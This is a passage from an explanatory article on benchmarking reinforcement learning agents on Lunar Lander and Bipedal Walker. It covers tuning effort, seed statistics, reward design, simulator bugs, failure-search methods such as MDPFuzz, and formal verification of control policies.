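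Some scores also include the effects of exploration, the random variation that an algorithm adds to its actions to discover better ones. If DQN picks 5% of its actions at random, a 300-step landing contains about 15 random actions, and some may come just above the ground. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* notes that its DQN training curves include exploratory actions, so the curves can understate how well the learned policy would score without exploration.

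Its final lander test uses 200 episodes, with the same environment seeds for every method. These precautions matter more for the lander than for the walker, because the lander's random opening push alone gives the scores of flawless landings a standard deviation of about 20 points, calculated from the code. The average over ten episodes then has a standard error of about 6 points, and the average over 200 episodes about 1.4. Using the same starts for every method removes most of the remaining error from the comparison.

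### Tuning effort

The best training settings differ from task to task. Stable Baselines3's *RL Baselines3 Zoo* provides tuned settings and trained agents for common tasks. Its example command for a settings search runs 1,000 trials of up to 50,000 steps each, or up to 50 million steps in total. If a researcher tunes a new algorithm this thoroughly but runs the older one with its default settings, the comparison mostly measures the difference in tuning.

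*PPO vs. SAC* (2026) compares the two algorithms on simulated space robots, giving both four million steps and five seeds. It lists as a limitation that its settings were tuned by hand, without an equal search budget for each algorithm.

The best score in a search overstates how well the winning settings perform. Suppose 16 settings are equally good, with a true average of 200, and each trial's score has a standard deviation of 20. The best of the 16 will score about 235 on average. SLM Lab's *Public Benchmark Data* tells contributors to use a search only to find settings, then train again with them and report the new result.

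*POISE* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It adds a term to TD3 and SAC that makes their control smoother, and the term's weight needs tuning. After choosing the weights, it repeats the comparison on five seeds not used to choose them. With TD3, the method still controlled the lander more smoothly than every other method in the comparison.

The lander results also show how much the tuning contributed. On the paper's roughness measure, where lower is better, the method scores 0.111 with a weight chosen for the lander and 0.208 with a weight set by one rule for all tasks. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose reporting this kind of gap, between an algorithm's performance when tuned separately for each task and its performance with one setting for all tasks. When the gap is large, users will have to tune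 the algorithm again for their own problem.

A choice that few papers would mention can change the result of a comparison. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds six later improvements to it, on Lunar Lander, three other small tasks and five miniature Atari games. DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large prediction errors. When they replaced it with squared error, DQN did much better on every task, and sometimes better than Rainbow. A researcher who compared Rainbow only with the usual DQN would have credited the six improvements with a gain that changing the loss could match.

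### Changes and bugs in the simulators

*RoAd-RL* still used version 2 of the lander in 2026, while SLM Lab had moved to version 3. According to the Farama Foundation, version 3 made three changes:

- It draws a new starting point for the wind pattern in every episode. Before this, consecutive windy episodes were not statistically independent, so an average over 100 of them contained less information than it seemed to.
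- It removes the simulated world completely between episodes. Leftovers from earlier episodes could previously make a run with a fixed seed come out differently.
- It widens the stated limits of the observations, from ±1.5 to ±2.5 for position, from ±5 to ±10 for velocity, and from ±π to ±2π for the angle.

None of these changes affects the reward, and wind is off by default, so otherwise identical setups probably score about the same on the two versions. The new limits mainly affect software that uses them to rescale the observations. The network then receives smaller numbers for the same flight, and settings tuned on version 2 may no longer be the best.

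SLM Lab warns against comparing its old and new results because the tasks' reward scales and physics differ. So PPO's drop from 214 to 165 on the lander is not evidence that the library's PPO got worse. The January figure also comes from the continuous version of the task.

Version 3 still has two documented bugs. The position of the side thrusters shifts, so the same thrust produces a different turning force at different angles. The observations also use inconsistent units. Users have to multiply the reported angular velocity by 2.5 to get radians per second, while the factors for horizontal and vertical speed are 5 and 7.5. A neural network can learn to compensate for this inconsistency, but a person who writes a requirement such as "angular velocity at most 0.5" would be allowing 1.25 radians per second.

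Both bugs affect every algorithm tested on the same version, so they don't obviously make a comparison unfair. But they limit what it shows, because an algorithm may be better at learning the lander's odd thrusters without being better at controlling a spacecraft.

### Ranking by the mean minus the standard deviation

Hugging Face ranks agents by their mean score minus the standard deviation, which favours agents whose scores vary little between episodes. On Bipedal Walker, an agent trained with augmented random search has the fourth-highest mean score, 329.08, but its standard deviation of 16.68 reduces its ranking score to 312.40 and puts it tenth. A SAC agent with a mean of 315.77 ranks just above it because its standard deviation is only 0.41, which gives it a ranking score of 315.36.

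The rule makes some sense for the normal walker, where the course varies little and a large spread usually means that something went wrong. But on the lander, it subtracts about 20 points even from an agent that lands perfectly every time, because the random push at the start makes its scores vary. All good landers lose roughly the same amount, so their order may not change much, but their ranking scores understate how well they fly.

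The standard deviation here measures how much scores vary between episodes of one trained agent. Comparing algorithms requires knowing how much results vary between training runs, which this figure doesn't measure.

### What five seeds can settle

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated runner with identical settings. They split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves clearly differed. A reader who saw the curves labeled as two different algorithms would have thought one was better. Obando-Ceron and Castro cite this work for the now common practice of using at least five independent runs.

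*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) also recommends reporting a bootstrap interval instead of a single average, and using the interquartile mean when combining many tasks. To compute the interval, a program draws a new sample from the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

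The following example is invented but realistic for the lander. Algorithm A trains an excellent agent in four runs and a poor one in the fifth. Algorithm B is slightly worse but consistent.

- A: 281, 278, 275, 272, 94
- B: 262, 258, 255, 252, 248

| Summary | A | B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best seed | 281 | 262 | A |
| Mean | 240 | 255 | B |
| Interquartile mean (here, the middle three) | 275 | 255 | A |
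| Seeds that reach 200 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | B |

The winner also depends on which seeds the researcher uses. If A fails in one training run out of five on average, about a third of five-seed experiments will contain no failures (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In those experiments, A wins by about 20 points on the mean as well.

The bootstrap interval for the mean runs from about 167 to 279 for A and from about 251 to 259 for B. *PPO vs. SAC* also uses five seeds. Because so few runs give little statistical power, it calls two algorithms distinguishable only when other evidence, such as intervals that don't overlap, supports the difference. By that standard, A and B are indistinguishable.

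Adding seeds reduces the uncertainty only slowly. Even with 100 runs of each algorithm, the expected gap of 15 points would be only about twice its standard error. Small tasks make that many runs practical. Obando-Ceron and Castro ran each of their variants 100 times on the lander, where a run takes less than two hours on an ordinary processor. They estimate that five runs on each of 57 full-size Atari games would take 34,200 hours on a graphics processor.

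The interquartile mean is less sensitive to one freak result, but it can discard the runs that matter most. A's failed run may be the most important fact about A for someone who can train only once. When tasks are pooled, the interquartile mean can also discard the results of whole tasks. The paper on AA-PDA pools ten seeds on each of 12 tasks, and the intervals for AA-PDA and TD3 overlap. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 30 of the 120 runs, enough to remove every run from three tasks. TD3's clear lead on Bipedal Walker is visible only in the separate results for each task, which the paper also gives.

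### When the reward favours one family of algorithms

Fair tuning and many seeds don't help if the reward suits one algorithm better than another. In *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*, Milano and Nolfi (2022) tested this with OpenAI's version of evolution strategies, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They used the hardcore walker and two simulated robots from PyBullet, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. Each algorithm trained ten times with the standard reward and ten times without that reward's bonus for staying upright. They then measured how far the best agent from each run travelled in five episodes.

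They show the distances only as boxplots, without listing the figures, so the table gives the direction of each effect.

| Task | Evolution strategies | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Walks without the bonus, stands still with it | Falls after a few steps without the bonus, does better with it | Fails in some runs without the bonus, does better with it | Similar average either way |
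| Walker2D | Walks without the bonus, stands still with it | Falls after a few steps without the bonus, does better with it | Fails without the bonus, does better with it | Similar average either way |
| Hardcore walker | Further without the bonus | Further without the bonus | Further without the bonus | Further without the bonus |

On the two PyBullet robots, whether evolution strategies or PPO looks better depends on the reward. With the standard reward, PPO learns to move forward and evolution strategies learn to stand. When the bonus is removed from that reward, evolution strategies learn to walk and PPO learns nothing useful. A researcher who tested only one of these rewards would have reported a clear winner without seeing that the other reverses the result.

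The explanation is probably how the algorithms explore. Evolution strategies change the network's weights and compare total scores. With a bonus of 1 point per step, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 1,000 points, far more than one that lunges forward and falls after 50. Evolution strategies therefore get stuck on standing still, like the beginners that do so on Bipedal Walker. Without the bonus, standing earns nothing and the lunge scores higher.

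PPO instead adds random variation to every action, and this variation is large at first, so the robot soon falls, whatever its network has learned. The bonus gives PPO something to improve before the robot can walk, because staying up for 60 steps scores higher than staying up for 50. SAC also acts at random, but it explores more effectively, and Milano and Nolfi suggest that this makes it less dependent on the bonus.

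The hardcore result is harder to explain. Milano and Nolfi describe the standard hardcore reward as including a bonus for staying upright, but in the standard code this is only the tilt term in the potential, worth a few points over a whole course. Such a small term seems unlikely to have held back four different algorithms. Their modified reward may differ from the standard one in other ways, or the result may be partly due to chance, since hardcore scores vary widely and each agent had only five test episodes.

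Milano and Nolfi conclude that comparing algorithms provides little evidence about them unless researchers optimize the reward for each algorithm. Their own comparison doesn't fully meet this standard. In an appendix to the preprint, they say they took PPO's settings from a collection of tuned values where they could. If the collection's maintainers had tuned those values on the standard reward, PPO was at a disadvantage once the bonus was removed.

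There is also a case for keeping the default reward. Comparing algorithms on it shows only which one learns best from that formula, but anyone can repeat the comparison. If each team may write its own reward, the team with the most time for reward design gains an advantage, much as it does with other kinds of tuning.

Comparing algorithms trained on different rewards is fair only if they are all scored on the same measure after training, such as distance travelled for the walker or the share of landings on the pad for the lander.

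## Finding the failures that an average score hides

A policy can fail fairly often and still have a high average score. The walker described earlier, which scores 335 on a clean run, can fall halfway in about one episode in eight and still average 300. The most it can fall and still reach that average ranges from about 8% of episodes, if it always falls right at the start, to 35%, if it always falls just before the end. The lander's threshold allows even more failures. A lander that scores 280 on the pad and 60 when it crashes after a gentle approach can crash in 36% of episodes and still average 200.

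### What 100 clean episodes establish

Counting crashes is better than relying on the average score, but a short test can't rule out rare crashes. If a policy crashes with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent episodes contain no crash is $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 100$ and $p = 3\%$, this is just under 5%. A hundred episodes without a crash therefore rule out crash rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

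In general, after $n$ episodes without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is about $3/n$. To show that a policy crashes less than once in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a crash. If one crash occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 episodes in total. The limit holds only for the conditions from which the tester drew the episodes.

A high average, a low measured failure rate and a guarantee are separate claims. A policy can pass the solved threshold and crash in one episode out of ten. It can also complete 30,000 random episodes without crashing, yet crash every time from one particular start. A guarantee has to cover every start in a stated range, so it requires a proof.

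### How a failure search works

Random tests spend most of their runs on starts that a good policy handles easily. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, tried to find failures faster by adapting fuzzing, a way of testing software with many randomly altered inputs. Their search alters only the start of an episode, because changing the scene halfway through could create a situation that would never occur. It works as follows:

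1. Draw many starts at random and run the policy from each.
2. Run it again from a slightly altered copy of each start. If the score changes a lot, mark the start as sensitive.
3. Pick a start, favouring sensitive ones, alter it slightly and run the policy.
4. If the policy crashes, record the start as a failure. Otherwise, keep the altered start if it led to a lower score than the original or to an unfamiliar sequence of states.
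5. Repeat from step 3 until the time is up.

The score thus measures how close a run came to failure. MDPFuzz recognizes unfamiliar sequences by fitting a statistical model to the states it has already seen and looking for runs that have low probability under the model.

Pang and colleagues tested a walker trained with TQC, from Stable Baselines3, on courses with stairs, pits and stumps. They searched for courses that made it fall by changing the order and type of the obstacles, but left flat ground between them so that a good enough walker could always get across. In 12 hours they tried about 6,600 altered courses and found 124 falls, averaged over three runs.

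So the walker fell in about 2% of tests. The library's agent for the standard hardcore course, presumably the one tested, averages 208 and, by the earlier estimate, fails to finish perhaps 40% of courses. The tests probably produced fewer falls because each lasted only 300 frames, or 6 simulated seconds. The 2% depends on the design of the test and on which cases the search tried, so it isn't an estimate of how often the walker falls in ordinary use.

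### The replication

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found several bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. Because of one bug, about 20% of the alterations to the walker's course had no effect, though fixing it did not change the result. The two researchers then rewrote the method from scratch and compared it with random testing and with a simpler fuzzer that doesn't check whether states are unfamiliar. Each method got 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks, including the walker and the lander.

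On the walker, MDPFuzz and a simpler version that doesn't look for unfamiliar states both found more falls than random testing. On the lander, all three methods did about equally well. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full version on every task, and on most tasks the full version took more than twice as long. Looking for unfamiliar states therefore seems unnecessary.

To investigate the tie on the lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the policy, also from Stable Baselines3, on 4 million evenly spaced opening pushes over one fixed landscape. It failed on about 0.5% of them. The pushes cover the same range as in the standard game, so these failures can occur under the benchmark's own conditions. They would lower the average score by only about a point, and an evaluation of 100 random episodes would miss them entirely about 61% of the time.

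The 0.5% includes only crashes and flights off the side of the screen, not landers that come to rest outside the flags or hover until time runs out.

Many of the failures came from pushes down and to the right. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a public lander policy using *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies, again on a fixed landscape. The game's physics is almost symmetric between left and right, so the asymmetry probably comes from the landscape or from a bias in the policy. Repeating the test on a mirror image of the landscape would show which.

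### Why a low score is a poor clue on the lander

A search should outperform random testing when failures cluster together, and Mazouni and Gotlieb expected the fuzzers to do so. I think the lander's reward is why they didn't. As noted earlier, an opening push *adds* to the score of a good landing, so a search that keeps the lower-scoring starts will drift towards gentle pushes, which are the easiest to handle.

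In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) found that safe landings after gentle pushes had low scores, and that MDPFuzz seemed to favour gentle pushes. Their own method ignores the score. A person states what makes the task hard, which for the lander is a strong push. The method then tests the most extreme values first and spreads the remaining tests evenly over the range.

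They tried it on a PPO lander that had failed in 164 of 100,000 random tests. The table compares their results with those of Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024). *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* gave each method 5,000 tests on policies from Stable Baselines3. MAP-Elites sorts runs by the policy's behaviour and keeps the lowest-scoring run of each kind. Novelty search looks only for new behaviour.

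| Search method | Tests until first lander failure (Lin and colleagues) | Lander failures compared with random (Mazouni and colleagues) | Walker failures compared with random (Mazouni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 533 | – | – |
| MDPFuzz | 616 | about the same | +17% |
| MAP-Elites | 567 | up to +206% | +30% |
| Novelty search | – | up to +152% | +56% |
| Hardest cases first | 70 | – | – |

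MAP-Elites was no faster than random testing at finding the first lander failure, but it found up to three times as many failures in total. This is probably because it keeps altering a start after the policy has failed from it, while MDPFuzz sets such starts aside. Once MAP-Elites has found one failure, it quickly finds neighbouring ones, so many of the failures in a large count may come from the same weakness.

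Mazouni and colleagues therefore also counted distinct kinds of failure, sorting lander runs by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending. MAP-Elites found up to 189% more kinds than random testing, but the failed runs it found ended in less varied states. They think the landers touched down in various places, some off the pad, and then hit the same edge of the terrain while trying to reach the pad.

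The default reward would encourage this. A lander that touches down at x = 0.5 can still gain 50 points by moving to the centre, so a policy may leave a safe position to get closer. If this interpretation is right, the search found a dangerous behaviour that the average score would barely reveal.

*DreamTest* (2026), which trains a model to predict failures, warns that failure counts can also mislead when they include tests that the agent failed during training but might now pass, or when a search starts from known failures and counts them again. It reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures.

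Testing the hardest cases first depends on a person guessing correctly which cases are hard. On Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the failures weren't quite where Lin and colleagues expected. Their method needed 444 tests to find a failure, compared with 96 for MDPFuzz.

Plain random testing is also very fast on the lander. The tests by Lin and colleagues took about 24 milliseconds each on a desktop processor, so the 30,000 episodes needed to establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 12 minutes. A clever search matters more when each test is slow or expensive.

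### Whether these failures matter

One objection to failure search is that it reports situations that ordinary play never reaches. Lin and colleagues allowed pushes up to one and a half times the standard maximum in each direction. More than half of the pushes in that range can't occur in the standard game, and their method tries the most extreme ones first. A policy that fails only on pushes that can't occur in the standard game has no defect by the benchmark's standards.

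Other agents could land from the same starts, so the tested policy's failures were avoidable mistakes. This doesn't show that those situations will ever come up in practice.

But the conditions in which someone uses a controller won't match the benchmark's either. Suppose a lander fails 0.5% of the time on the benchmark, and all its failures come from the down-and-right corner, which covers 5% of the possible pushes. It then fails 10% of the time in that corner. A craft that usually arrives moving down and to the right could fail up to 20 times as often as it does on the benchmark.

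Known failures can also help improve a policy. Pang and colleagues retrained a network for avoiding aircraft collisions on the failures they had found, with the correct actions added by hand. A new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, down from 139. The network's average reward on ordinary cases stayed the same.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about which conditions count. A search finds examples of failure, but estimating how often the policy will meet them requires random samples from the expected conditions, including different terrain. The lander searches described here kept the landscape and the random variation in the engines fixed, so a starting state that passed might fail on other terrain.

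### Wind and gravity

Lunar Lander has built-in settings for testing a policy under changed conditions. Users can turn on wind, for which the Farama Foundation lists a default strength of 15 and a recommended maximum of 20. The wind combines two waves with periods of about 200 and 314 steps, so it usually changes direction every few seconds. The agent can detect it only through its effect on the lander's motion. A separate turbulence setting twists the craft.

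*Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* measured how much harder wind makes the task. Without wind, PPO agents landed in nearly every episode. After a million training steps, agents that trained and flew in wind landed in 81.2% of episodes, and two of the training runs never reached 90%. The paper's method, PPL, replaces the reward with target speeds for descent, sideways movement and rotation, and reinforces actions that bring the lander closer to them. Agents trained with it landed in 84.6% of episodes in wind.

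In about half of PPL's failures in wind, the lander ran out of time before it touched the ground. A test that counts only crashes would miss these failures. Some of the windy episodes may be impossible for any policy, so the remaining failures aren't necessarily all mistakes.

These agents were trained in wind. A policy trained only in calm air has never had to correct for a steady sideways force, so it would probably do worse unless it had learned a rule that still works in wind. PPL aims to teach such rules, and the paper reports that its policies keep working well in harder conditions. In a separate game about steering through gaps, PPL agents trained in moderate wind passed every test in strong wind.

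Users can also change gravity from its default of -10 to anything between 0 and -12. With the engine figures used earlier for hovering, firing the main engine on every frame slows a falling lander by about 0.15 units per second per frame at the default setting, but only about 0.11 at -12. The engine is just as strong, but the stronger gravity cuts the lander's net braking by about a quarter. A policy that brakes at the last safe moment under default gravity would therefore brake too late at -12.

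### What a proof can cover

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove a policy is safe. In 19 of 20 attempts on Mountain Car, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues compared ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure. Random testing of the same policy found one after about 2,200 tests on average.

Formal verification checks a whole set of starting states at once. It either confirms that the policy always meets the specification or returns a counterexample, such as a complete run that violates the specification, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023).

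One technique calculates bounds on the states a lander could reach at each step. Suppose the lander is descending at between 1.0 and 1.2 units per second. If the policy fires the main engine for every state in that range, the speed on the next frame lies between about 0.85 and 1.05. If it fires for only some of them, the speed could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.4, because the lander speeds up by 0.2 when the engine is off. If the range never includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe from every state in the starting range. But the range can widen at each step, and it may soon include crashes that could never happen.

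*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines this technique with a slower, exact one, in which the network and the physics are written as linear constraints and a solver looks for any run that breaks the requirement. The paper applies this approach to a small lander policy with a memory of earlier observations. The modelled wind can take any allowed value at every step, so a proof covers every allowed sequence of gusts, including the worst.

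The proof for the lander covers only a fixed number of steps and an agent that receives five observations instead of the usual eight. It also assumes piecewise-linear physics. In the real game, the thrust's direction depends on the sine and cosine of the tilt, and Box2D calculates what happens when the legs hit the ground. Hosseini and colleagues note that a piecewise-linear model can approximate such physics to any desired accuracy. A proof about the approximation applies to the game only if it accounts for the remaining error.

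Other proofs cover single decisions instead of whole flights. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) examines a network with five layers of 20 neurons that controls Rocket Lander, a related simulation of a Falcon 9 booster. One requirement is that when the rocket is tilted by 6 to 20 degrees and isn't rotating back, at least one of two steering outputs must have the sign that corrects the tilt. The method calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that the network meets this requirement. A network could meet it every time and still crash, for example by descending too fast.

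A guarantee for a complete manoeuvre is possible in simpler cases. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof for a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The proof shows that the spacecraft will eventually dock from anywhere within a bounded region, and never above a safe speed. According to the report, such methods currently work only for systems with few observations and actions and fairly simple dynamics. Bipedal Walker would be much harder to verify because it has 24 observations, four motors and legs that repeatedly hit uneven ground.
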